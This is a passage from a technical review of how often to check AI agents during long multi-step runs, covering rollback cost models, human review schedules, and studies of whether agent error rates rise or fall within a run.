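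P(i, j) = (1 − ε(i+1)) × (1 − ε(i+2)) × … × (1 − ε(j)).

The expected cost of that segment, retries included, is (j − i + c)/P(i, j). If V(i) is the lowest expected cost of finishing the run from a correct state at step i, then

V(i) = the minimum over j > i of [(j − i + c)/P(i, j) + V(j)].

This is a dynamic programme, which solves a long problem by first solving its shorter endings. It starts at the final check, which every run must have, so V(n) = 0. It then works backwards, recording the best place for the next check at each step. For 300 steps it compares about 45,000 segments, which takes a fraction of a second. The value of c can also vary with j, for example when the test suite grows with the program.

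Suppose ε is 4% near the end and c = 1. One step before the end, the agent can only take that step and face the final check, at an expected cost of 2/0.96, or 2.08. With six steps left, going straight to the final check has an expected cost of 8.94, and adding a check halfway would raise it to 9.04. With seven steps left, an extra check after three or four of them lowers the expected cost from 10.65 to 10.41.

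When the error rate changes slowly, the best checking interval at each step is close to k* for the error rate at that step. With c = 1, this interval is about 9.5 steps at an error rate of 1%, 6.6 at 2%, 5.3 at 3% and 4.5 at 4%. A fourfold rise in the error rate roughly halves the interval, in line with the square-root rule.

The table shows the effect of this adjustment in a 300-step run whose error rate jumps from 1% to 4% halfway through, again with c = 1. The figures are in steps and include retries and checks.

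| Schedule | Cost of first half | Cost of second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps, then every 5 | 182.4 | 220.8 | 403.2 |
| Every 6 steps throughout | 185.9 | 223.6 | 409.4 |
| Every 5 steps throughout | 189.3 | 220.8 | 410.0 |
| Every 10 steps throughout | 182.4 | 248.2 | 430.6 |

The first row shows the optimal schedule. The best even schedule takes only 6 more steps, or 1.5% of the total. If the error rate rises in a straight line from 1% to 4% instead of jumping, the difference shrinks to about 2 steps.

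A worse mistake is to choose the interval from the early part of the run and keep it. An operator who measures a 1% error rate in the first half and checks every 10 steps throughout uses 27 more steps than the optimum. Checking every 5 steps from the start, as the late error rate requires, uses only 7 more than the optimum. An operator who suspects that the error rate rises, but does not know when, can therefore use the shorter interval for the whole run and add few steps.

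Late steps have no special importance in the rollback model. If the error rate fell from 4% to 1% instead, the best schedule would be the same one in reverse and would take the same total work. This is because checks are perfect, so an error never survives beyond its segment, and an early mistake wastes no more work than a late one.

### Whether a second attempt resembles the first

The formula assumes that a redone segment is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the formal version of the policy, the model receives only the current state of the chain, and a rollback restores that state exactly. An agent's context also contains the record of the failed attempt, and the operator has to decide what to do with it.

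If the harness deletes the record of a failed attempt, the agent starts again with the same context and the same hazard. It may then make the same mistake for the same reason, such as an ambiguous instruction. If the harness keeps the record, the agent can learn what went wrong, but its context is longer than before. In the optimal schedule above, the agent takes about 350 steps to complete 300, so keeping every failed attempt would add about 50 steps of discarded work to the context. If the hazard depends on context length, the step number no longer determines it, and the dynamic programme has to track both step number and context length.

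How much this matters depends mostly on whether mistakes recur. If first attempts succeed with probability p and retries with probability q, a segment takes (k + c) × (1 + (1 − p)/q) units of work on average. For segments of 10 steps with an error rate of 1% per step, doubling the error rate on retries adds only 1% to the work, because few segments need a retry. If retries succeed half as often as first attempts, the work rises by 10%. For segments of 5 steps with an error rate of 4%, these increases are 4% and 18%, so recurring mistakes add more work where errors are already common.

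Zhao and colleagues also give bounds on the expected cost that hold even if attempts are not independent. If the hazard always stays between two values, including after every rollback, the expected cost lies between the formula's results for those values. With a check every 6 steps, c = 1 and a hazard between 1% and 4%, the cost is between 1.24 and 1.49 per step of progress. That range is much wider than the difference between an even schedule and the best uneven one, so an operator who doesn't know how retries behave has little reason to fine-tune the timing.

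### When a person does the checking

People correct agents differently from the way automatic rollback does. Zhou and colleagues describe the routine of their first eight participants as confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, searched for the error in 35 and corrected it in 33. The pattern was less reliable when it was unclear what counted as wrong. Participants missed an error in five trials. Three of these were in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where the agent carried on after its first mistake and people expected it to recover later.

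A person who finds the faulty step can keep the correct steps before it, and Zhou and colleagues built their model on this. Suppose the user last confirmed step i and next checks at step j. The check itself takes some time. If everything is correct, the run continues from j. If step m was the first wrong one, the user reads steps i+1 to m to find it, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the last confirmed step becomes m − 1. The model multiplies the time for each case by its probability, and a dynamic programme works backwards from the final check to find the schedule with the lowest expected time. The model leaves out the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to explain every error wherever the checks are.

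With evenly spread errors, the user reads about half the interval and the agent redoes about half. For small error rates, the best interval is therefore about

√(2 × confirmation time / (ε × (reading time + redoing time))),

with reading and redoing times per step. The factor of 2 is back because the agent keeps its correct work. It cancels again if reading a step takes as long as redoing it, since the search then costs as much as the work it saves. In the paper's simulated image-editing task, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, reading a step takes 3, redoing it takes 10, and the agent gets 9% of steps wrong. The formula gives an interval of about four steps.

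In one of the paper's simulations, a 16-step task had an error rate of 10% for the first five steps, 25% for the next four and 5% for the last seven. The algorithm placed checks closest together among the four steps with the 25% rate. In another simulation, the error rate was constant but the time to confirm rose from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 at the last, and the checks moved further apart towards the end. Like more expensive late inspections in the inspection model, slower late checks can offset the effect of a late rise in the error rate on check spacing. Late checks are likely to be slower when a reviewer has more work to take in.

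Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedules with randomly placed checks, simulating 5,000 runs for each setting. The computed schedule was only slightly faster than random placement with the best average number of checks. As in the inspection model, most of the benefit came from choosing the right number of checks.

### What the study of 48 people compared

The study that found the 13.54% saving in time and the 81% preference for intermediate checks used three simulated tasks: shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and *Overcooked* (16 steps). The schedules were based on assumed accuracies of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step, respectively. Average completion time fell from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for *Overcooked* and 7.5% for image editing.

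Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. The benefit shrinks because the agent has less time to build on a later mistake before the final check finds it.

The study did not compare evenly spaced checks with checks that become more frequent during a task. The comparison could hardly have shown a difference, because the study assumed the same accuracy at every step.

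Users took 38% less time over each confirmation with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, because they had fewer steps to consider. For human reviewers, then, longer segments take longer to check, which favours shorter segments than if every check took the same time.

Participants also gave a reason to check more often at the start. One compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until the employee had done the task correctly several times. Zhou and colleagues describe how to schedule checks this way, starting with a cautious estimate of the agent's accuracy and updating it after each success or failure. Suppose the starting estimate is equivalent to having seen nine correct steps and one wrong one. After 20 more correct steps, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 3.3%, and the best interval between checks under the rollback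 formula with c = 1 grows from 2.6 steps to 5.0. An operator still learning about an agent may therefore check less often as the run goes on, even if the agent's true error rate rises somewhat.

### Even spacing for locating the faulty step

Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that evenly spaced checks are the best possible under certain conditions, whatever the error rates of the individual steps. This result only seems to contradict the case for uneven checks, because Emadi's schedules serve a different purpose.

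Emadi studies how to trace the outcome of a long process back to the step that caused it. Suppose a developer has records of many runs and knows only whether each one succeeded. To judge a particular step, the developer compares the outcomes of runs that differ at that step. Each later step makes the difference harder to detect, because good and bad intermediate states can lead to similar results. If each step preserves a fraction η of the signal, the number of runs needed to judge a step grows in proportion to (1/η)^d, where d is the number of steps from there to the next point at which the developer sees a result.

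An intermediate check shortens this distance. The step at the start of the longest gap between checks is the hardest to judge, so Emadi looks for the schedule that makes the longest gap as short as possible. This schedule is called minimax-optimal because it minimises the worst case. When every step loses the same share of the signal, even spacing is optimal. With m checks before the end, a run of H steps has m + 1 gaps, and the longest cannot be shorter than the average, H/(m + 1), which even spacing achieves apart from rounding.

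Emadi illustrates the theorem with a 20-step process in which 90% of the signal survives each step. The process has three checks before the final one.

| Schedule | Checks after steps | Longest gap | Worst-case error in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Random | 2, 13, 14 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dense early | 2, 4, 6 | 14 | 0.77 |
| Dense late | 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 0.77 |

All four error figures equal 1 − 0.9^L, where L is the longest gap, so the test illustrates the theorem but is not independent evidence for it. The late-dense schedule needs about 2.6 times as many runs as the even one to judge its worst-placed step. This schedule is extreme because it has no check in the first 13 steps. The square-root rule would never leave such a gap for a moderate rise in the error rate.

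If some steps lose more of the signal than others, spacing the checks evenly is no longer optimal. Emadi then places each check as late as possible while every step before it can still be judged from the available data. In one example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the early contacts lose much more of the signal than the later ones. One intermediate check is enough, and the method places it after contact 16. Checks are closer together where the signal is lost fastest, which may not be where errors are most common.

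This criterion does not include the error rate, so a step that almost never fails counts as much as one that fails often. The aim is to be able to judge every step. The square-root rule and the rollback formula minimise the expected cost of a run, so they give more weight to steps where errors are likely. Emadi's theorem therefore does not contradict them. A developer can use both approaches on the same agent by spacing checks evenly over a set of trial runs to find where runs go wrong, then using the measured error rates to schedule checks in ordinary use.

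## Whether the error rate rises during a run

The inspection and rollback models both take the hazard as an input. Most of the debate about how an agent's hazard changes relies on data from METR's runs of agents on software and research tasks. The data record how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it, but not the step at which a failed run went wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the hazard within a run from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

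### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord proposed a constant hazard in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, and it fitted agents better than people. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes.

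Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model and for people, which would mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer and larger models had a lower hazard overall, but the shape parameter was unrelated to model size. The Weibull curve fitted no better overall than the log-logistic curve METR uses, since each was the better fit for seven models.

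Less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

Using a shape parameter of 0.6 instead of a constant hazard matters most for very short and very long tasks. If an agent completes tasks of a given length half the time, its success rate on tasks twice as long is 35%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. It succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about 1/1,160 as long as those it completes half the time, compared with 1/70 as long under a constant hazard.

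If the hazard followed the same curve within a single run, it would be 40% as high at step 200 as at step 20. The square-root rule would then make the interval between checks 58% longer at step 200, so an operator would check less often late in a run. But Hamilton also warned that task length and task difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, so a curve drawn across many tasks may not describe how the hazard changes within any one of them.

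### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Suppose half of an agent's runs are on easy tasks, with a constant hazard of 1% per step, and half are on hard tasks, with a constant hazard of 5%. At the first step, the average hazard is 3%. Runs on hard tasks go wrong sooner, so easy runs make up a growing share of those still free of errors. After 50 steps, 60.5% of the easy runs and 7.7% of the hard runs have had no error. Easy runs are then 89% of the error-free runs, and the average hazard across all the error-free runs is about 1.45%.

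Statisticians use the term "frailty" for an unobserved factor that multiplies the hazard of a task or run for its whole duration. Ord (2025) warned in a footnote that some tasks may be easier per unit of time than others, and that averaging over them would make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

The last column of the table gives the interval from the square-root rule when one check counts as the same loss as one step taken after an undetected error.

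| Steps without an error | Share of easy runs | Average hazard | Interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% | 8.2 steps |
| 10 | 60% | 2.6% | 8.8 steps |
| 20 | 70% | 2.2% | 9.5 steps |
| 50 | 89% | 1.45% | 11.7 steps |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% | 13.7 steps |

Frailty can even hide a rising hazard. Suppose the hazard rises over the first 50 steps of every run, from 1% to 1.5% on easy tasks and from 5% to 7.5% on hard ones. The average hazard among the error-free runs still falls, from 3% to about 1.9%.

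Differences between tasks can also have the opposite effect and raise the average error rate at late steps, if those steps come mostly from hard tasks. A rising or falling average is therefore weak evidence about how the error rate changes within a single run, unless the average covers the same tasks at every step.

### Checking less often after a good start

An operator who cannot tell easy runs from hard ones should still plan for the average hazard in the table. The inspection model works unchanged here, because F(t) can describe a mixed population as well as a single machine. Each passed check makes it more likely that the run is easy, so the next interval can be longer even though no single run is improving.

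Lengthening the intervals between checks helps only a little in this example. If runs have no fixed end, the best even schedule checks about every 11 steps and costs about 2% more than the schedule with lengthening intervals. Knowing in advance which tasks are hard would help more, because the operator could then check hard runs every 6 steps and easy runs every 14. The even schedule would cost 7% more than this one.

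If a check after 10 steps finds an error, the chance that the task is hard rises from 50% to 81%, and the expected hazard rises to 4.2% per step. The next check should then come sooner, whatever the step number.

Maintenance engineers face the same problem with components of mixed quality. *An Age-Based Inspection and Replacement Policy for Heterogeneous Components* (Scarf, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2009) studies bearings in the traction motors of a commuter railway. The railway used 2,296 motors and recorded 39 bearing failures during the study. Scarf and colleagues supposed that these failures came from a small group of weak bearings that typically failed after about three years, and that the rest would last much longer.

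When the two groups have clearly different lifetimes, the best policy is to inspect during the early years, then stop, and replace the bearing at a fixed age. By the time inspections stop, most weak bearings have been found or have failed. In the railway example, this policy cost 5 to 10% less than replacement at a fixed age without inspections, and the saving over inspection alone was larger. Scarf and colleagues contrast this policy with earlier ones for rising defect rates, under which inspections become more frequent as a component approaches replacement. If the two groups have similar lifetimes, the best policy is to continue inspections until replacement.

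The size of the saving is uncertain because Scarf and colleagues had to assume the lifetimes of the strong bearings. They also warn against setting the replacement age from one Weibull curve fitted to a mixed population, because that age would suit neither group. The same caution applies to using a single Weibull shape from METR's tasks to schedule checks for every run.

Later studies found savings of a similar size. *A study of a two-phase inspection policy for a preparedness system* (Cavalcante, Scarf and de Almeida, 2011) considered a valve in a gas network that, like the idle fire pump, is needed only in an emergency. Inspecting often at first and infrequently later saved about 5% compared with inspecting at a single frequency, provided the weak and strong valves had quite different lifetimes. *An aperiodic inspection and replacement policy based on the delay-time model* (Lima, Paiva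 and colleagues, 2025) found that letting intervals vary freely saved up to 6.4%.

### Why one success curve cannot settle the question

The mixture example shows that a constant hazard can look like a falling one. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out which hazards within a task are compatible with a given success curve. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

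exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where k is the Weibull shape within each task, s is a scale and Z is the task's frailty. Tasks of every length have the same distribution of Z. The observed success curve is the average of this expression over all values of Z.

For one family of frailties, the positive stable distributions, the average of exp(−Z × u) is exp(−u^α), with α between 0 and 1. Setting u = (t/s)^k gives

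S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^(αk)).

This is a Weibull curve with shape αk. If all tasks are equally hard per unit of length, α is 1 and the curve has the true shape k. The more tasks differ in difficulty, the smaller α is and the flatter the curve. A measured shape of 0.6 could come from a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.6, α = 1), stays constant (k = 1, α = 0.6) or rises in proportion to progress (k = 2, α = 0.3).

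Since α cannot exceed 1, the measured shape is a lower limit on the true one. Zhao proves that this limit holds for every distribution of frailty and that every true shape above it is possible. More data of the same kind would not identify the true shape, because the different explanations predict exactly the same curve. In one simulation with a constant hazard and varying frailty, Zhao obtained a fitted shape of 0.532, lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models.

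The same limit applies to METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/t50)^β), where t50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The shape parameter within each task must be at least β, so a steep enough curve can rule out a constant or falling hazard within this model, but no curve of either kind can rule out a rising hazard.

With a log-logistic curve, if the task length for 80% success is more than a quarter of the length for 50% success, β is above 1 and the hazard within tasks must rise. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The ratio is 0.254, which is too close to a quarter to settle the question because the estimates are so noisy.

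Hamilton's fits show that success falls more slowly with task length than a single constant hazard would predict. Tasks of mixed difficulty are enough to explain that, so the fits do not show that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord's change of mind is based on the same fits.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task several times separates the two explanations, because the task's frailty is the same each time. In the mixture example, an agent completes 59% of 20-step tasks and 40% of 40-step tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the 40-step rate would be lower, at 35%, the square of 59%. But if the agent attempts each 20-step task twice, both attempts succeed 40% of the time, which matches the 40-step rate. A constant hazard within each task implies this match, because two fresh runs of 20 steps carry the same risk as one run of 40.

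If the hazard rises during a run, steps 21 to 40 are riskier than the first 20 steps of a fresh run, so two 20-step runs are more likely to both succeed than one 40-step run is to succeed. In Zhao's model, two runs of length t both succeed as often as a single run of length 2^(1/k) × t, where k is the shape parameter. The single run is 1.41 times as long as each short run when k is 2, and 3.2 times as long when k is 0.6.

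An operator can use this comparison to test for a rising hazard without assuming a Weibull form or any other formula. If the average hazard up to a given length never rises with that length, the chance that two runs of the same length both succeed cannot exceed the chance that one run of twice the length succeeds.

METR's tasks seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, whereas about 60% would be expected to if runs were independent.

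### The prefix assumption

Comparing a 20-step task with a 40-step one also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a shorter task. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task has only one length.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 45% of 48-step tasks. The hazard may rise sharply within a run, with the agent getting through the first half of the long tasks 90% of the time, as on the short tasks, but then completing the second half only 50% of the time. Or the longer tasks may be harder from the first step, so that the agent has a 67% chance of completing each half and the hazard is the same in both. Both explanations give a 45% success rate on the long tasks.

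Zhao proves that this problem is general. Whenever success falls with task length, a single survival curve can pass through the results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Outcomes recorded only at the end of a run can contradict this prefix assumption in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks, but they cannot reveal the more likely problem, that longer tasks have harder early steps than shorter ones.

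The first explanation calls for more frequent checks late in a long task, and the second for more frequent checks throughout it.

### The same steps in short and long tasks

Zhao tested the prefix assumption directly by giving Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Every result stayed between 0 and 9. The 24-step version was exactly the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so any difference on those steps had to come from the task being longer.

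In the first experiment, the model attempted each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs and 573 of the 800 long runs. Of the 100 chains, 65 had more correct runs in the short version, 17 had more in the long version and 18 had the same number in both. If the longer task made no difference, each chain would be equally likely to have more correct runs in either version, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

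Zhao repeated the comparison on new chains and on a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for which the lengths were 48 and 96. The recommended settings are the ones Qwen's developers advise, and they make the output less random than the standard setting does. The last column gives the result of a separate test within the longer runs.

| Model and experiment | Lengths | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps | Shortfall in the test within longer runs |
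|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first experiment | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 49.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, repeat at the same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 52.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, repeat at recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 63.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B, third experiment | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 60.4 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 13.2 points |

Some of the loss on gpt-oss-20b may come from unreadable answers, which Zhao counted as wrong. The 800 runs at length 96 included 69 of these. Even if all 69 had been correct on the first 48 steps, the loss would still be at least 22.8 points.

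For Qwen3-8B at the recommended settings, the loss was concentrated just before step 24. Among runs that had been correct so far, 1.8% went wrong between steps 19 and 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The hazard at a given step thus depended on the number of steps remaining as well as the number completed.

### Faster accumulation of errors in the second half

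The test within longer runs needs no comparison between tasks. If the hazard does not rise on average, a model's chance of completing all 48 steps of a chain should be at least the square of its chance of completing the first 24. Zhao estimated both this minimum and the chance of completing all 48 steps from each chain's eight runs, then averaged the difference across chains. In the first experiment, the chance of completing all 48 steps was on average 49.5 percentage points below the minimum.

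Some chains must have accumulated hazard faster in the second half to produce the shortfall. Frailty cannot explain it, because the test compares each chain with itself. Differences between runs of the same chain cannot explain it either, because a mix of good and bad runs with constant hazards would leave more runs correct at step 48 than the minimum. The test does not show how many chains were affected, or whether the hazard rose at every step.

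This is the clearest evidence for a hazard that rises within a run, and it appeared in both models. Its main weakness is that each model wrote one long answer without tools, files, feedback from an environment, or checks to help it recover. A coding agent sees error messages and test results as it works and takes different kinds of steps, so the pattern may not hold for coding agents.

The effect also appeared when steps did not depend on each other. In one version, Zhao wrote out the correct starting value for every calculation, so an earlier mistake could not carry over. The longer task still reduced accuracy on the first 24 steps by 3.6 points, and in the within-run test, errors again accumulated faster in the second half. Because accuracy was much higher in this version and the model did not have to find its place in a list, Zhao draws no conclusion about whether dependence makes the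 effect stronger.

### The part played by longer input

The 48-step task differs from the 24-step one mainly in that the lists are longer and the model has to give more results. To separate these differences, Zhao added versions in which the model received either short or long lists but had to give only the first 24 results. These versions needed an extra sentence of instructions, so the comparison has three parts.

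Qwen3-8B lost 9.5 points in total. The longer lists accounted for a loss of 11.5 points and the request for more results for a loss of 1.3, while the extra sentence appeared to help by 3.3. Only the effect of the longer lists was clearly different from zero. These lists added just 144 tokens to the input, far fewer than researchers usually use to study the effects of long contexts.

For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 points, about half of the loss. The request for more results accounted for 11.4 points and the extra sentence for 3.3.

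The longer lists were in the prompt from the start, so this part of the effect does not come from progress through the run. An operator could predict it from the input size before the first step. But the longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write 1.42 times as much text, and Zhao could not tell whether the errors came from looking up entries in a longer list or from the longer reasoning.

In another version, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task, so the later calculations were no harder in themselves. Restarting shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment does not show which of the two helped. In practice, an operator would need to check that the value at step 24 was correct.

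In this experiment, a fresh start made the model more reliable. It would have had the opposite effect if agents became more reliable by surviving the early part of a task, as the falling-hazard reading of METR's data suggests.

### METR's data with repeated runs

Zhao also applied the comparison between pairs of runs to two releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The releases overlap, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Zhao examined the strongest agents in each release separately, those with a 50% success length of at least 100 minutes.

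OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in both of two runs on a task about as often as it succeeded in a single run on a task 1.36 times as long. Under a constant hazard, the longer task would have been twice as long. The ratio of 1.36 corresponds to a Weibull shape of about 2.2, though the 95% interval runs from just above 1 to about 5. In the main analysis of the newer release, the interval for the shape was entirely above 1 for nine of the ten strongest agents. In the older release, it was above 1 for all five.

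None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval entirely below 1 for any model, so repeated runs do not support the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred from single success curves.

A study by Merlet Echavarría, cited by Zhao, supports the same conclusion. It measured the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs in a group succeed. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the equivalent length for a single run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, this result corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.6.

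However, the evidence for a rising hazard depends on several conditions, one of which is that repeated runs are independent. Runs launched together may share a technical fault that makes them succeed or fail together more often, which looks like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches. The intervals remained above 1 for all five of the strongest agents in the older release, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer one.

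The result also depends on the source of the human times, which METR measured for some tasks and estimated for others. On the tasks with measured times alone, none of the ten strongest agents in the newer release had an interval entirely above 1. Zhao considers two possible reasons, a different mix of tasks and errors in the human times, but the data do not show the cause.

The most serious condition is the prefix assumption, which failed in Zhao's own experiments. If longer tasks have harder beginnings, success falls faster with length and the estimated shape is too high. A shape above 1 may then mean only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. METR's data fit this explanation and a hazard that rises during each run equally well.

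*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper submitted at about the same time, independently reached a similar result. According to Zhao, it used repeated runs to estimate how frailty varies between METR's tasks and found shapes above 1 after correcting for that variation. It assumed that difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length and acknowledged that this cannot be tested with METR's data.

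Zhao's chains show how much the prefix assumption can matter. Zhao applied the anonymous paper's method to one set of runs and got a shape of 7.45 using only the final outcomes of tasks of different lengths, and 4.20 using the progress of runs within 48-step tasks. The exact size of the gap is unreliable because the method can err even when its assumptions hold. But Zhao saw the same clear separation between the two estimates in only one of 240 simulations that satisfied the prefix assumption.

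### A steeper decline in ten open models

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) appeared to find the opposite of Hamilton's result. The study tested ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. Average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a human up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks of over 2 hours.

Khanal and colleagues concluded that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if the chance of failure per step were constant. They assumed that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours were four times as long as those in the shortest band. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so a constant chance of failure would give 0.758^4, or 33%, on the longer ones, but it completed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of the shortest tasks, which would give 28.6% at twice the length, but it completed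 12.1% of tasks in the 5-to-30-minute band.

The conclusion depends on how many times longer the long tasks are assumed to be than the short ones. Measured in human time, a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most 5 minutes. With a factor of six, the predicted completion rate is 19% for Qwen3 30B, slightly below its actual result, and 2.3% for Mistral Nemo, which completed 12.1%. Tasks over 2 hours are at least 24 times as long as the shortest ones. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so at a constant error rate it would have completed at most 17% of the tasks over 2 hours, but it completed 79.8%.

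When task length is measured by the time a person would need, success falls more slowly than under a constant hazard, as in METR's data, and tasks of mixed difficulty could again explain this. The result might be different if length were measured in the agent's steps, because human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks taking a person as long need 15 to 25.

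They attribute the steep decline to correlated errors, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. But if the total number of errors stays the same, clustering makes error-free runs more common. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, 37% of 100-step runs contain no error. If the same number of errors come in groups of ten, about 90% of runs contain none. Persistent mistakes can lower the success rate by preventing recovery, but this does not mean that first errors become more frequent later in a run.

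Some results suggest that the longer tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Every task had three to six subtasks, so the first subtask of a long task may have been larger. More frequent checks late in a run would not have helped with these failures, because they happened at the start.

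The decline also depended on the type of task. On software tasks, the average share of the work completed correctly fell from 90% in the shortest band to 44% in the longest. On document tasks, it fell only from 74% to 71%. A general rise in the error rate as a run progresses would not explain such a large difference, although software tasks may have needed more steps. The limits on steps and tokens could also have contributed, because a run that reaches a limit fails even if its work was accurate.

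### How to measure the hazard directly

Directly measuring the error rate at each step requires repeating the same tasks in runs of equal length and recording the step of the first uncorrected error, if any, in each run. Successful runs must be included because the hazard at a step is the share of still-correct runs that make their first uncorrected error there. In failed coding runs, for example, the median decisive error came at step 7, but this does not show whether the hazard was higher at step 7 than at step 20.

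The runs should have the same length because the error rate at a given step can depend on the length of the whole task, as it did in Zhao's experiments. But agents choose their own actions, so two runs of the same task rarely have the same number of steps. Evaluators could instead define progress by fixed milestones, such as gotree commands that already work, and record whether the program is still correct at each milestone. This would exclude errors that the agent repairs before the next milestone.

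When tasks are alike, evaluators need only a modest number of runs. If the hazard were 1% per step for the first 50 steps and 2% for the next 50, they would detect the difference four times out of five with about 85 runs of 100 steps. With mixed tasks, they would have to run each task more than once and compare its later steps with its earlier ones, as in Zhao's test. That test needs only two runs per task and two milestones, the first halfway to the second, though more of each would make the result more precise.

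To also test the prefix assumption, evaluators would need tasks of different lengths with identical beginnings. Benchmarks that already repeat their runs could collect most of these data by recording whether the work in each run was still correct at one milestone chosen in advance.

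## Causes of worse performance late in a run

An agent's error rate can climb during a run for several reasons, and the right checking schedule depends on the cause. The context grows with every step, which may make each step harder to get right. A longer task has more steps that depend on each other, so a mistake has more chances to spoil the result. The record of a mistake also stays in the context and may lead to more mistakes. Later steps may be harder than early ones. The agent's behaviour may also drift gradually from its instructions or goal.

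### Number of steps and length of context

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of more steps from that of a longer context. The study covered 10,664 runs of nine models on artificial tasks that a program could score exactly. Six models were open, with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three were commercial. In three of the four task types, the model received a series of operations and had to update account balances, track a variable's value among distractions, or edit a short string. In the fourth, it used a tool to follow a hidden chain one node at a time.

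For the first three task types, Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled.

| Version | What the model received | Fall in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full record | 36% |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent turns and the current state | 50% |
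| Padded | All operations in a single prompt | 33% |

At these rates, a model that completed 90% of 2-step tasks would complete 61% of 32-step tasks in the natural version and 36% in the compressed one. The natural and compressed slopes differed significantly (p = 0.000003), but the natural and padded slopes did not. Models did best in the natural version at every length.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, and warns developers against cutting the context to save money. The warning is sound, but the experiment does not establish the cause, because none of its three versions changed only the length of the context. As Mittal acknowledges, the compressed version also removed the model's record of its earlier work, so models may have done worse because they lacked information they needed. In the padded version, the prompt still grew with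 the number of operations.

Success fell most sharply on the tool task. Seven of the nine models completed every 2-step chain, but none completed more than a third of the 16-step chains. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of 8-step chains but only 13% of 16-step chains. With a constant hazard, it would have completed 76% of the 16-step chains. As with METR's tasks, either a rising hazard or harder early steps in the longer chains could explain this.

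Mittal also projects a 42% success rate on 8-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, so this projection and similar ones for longer tasks do not follow from the stated model.

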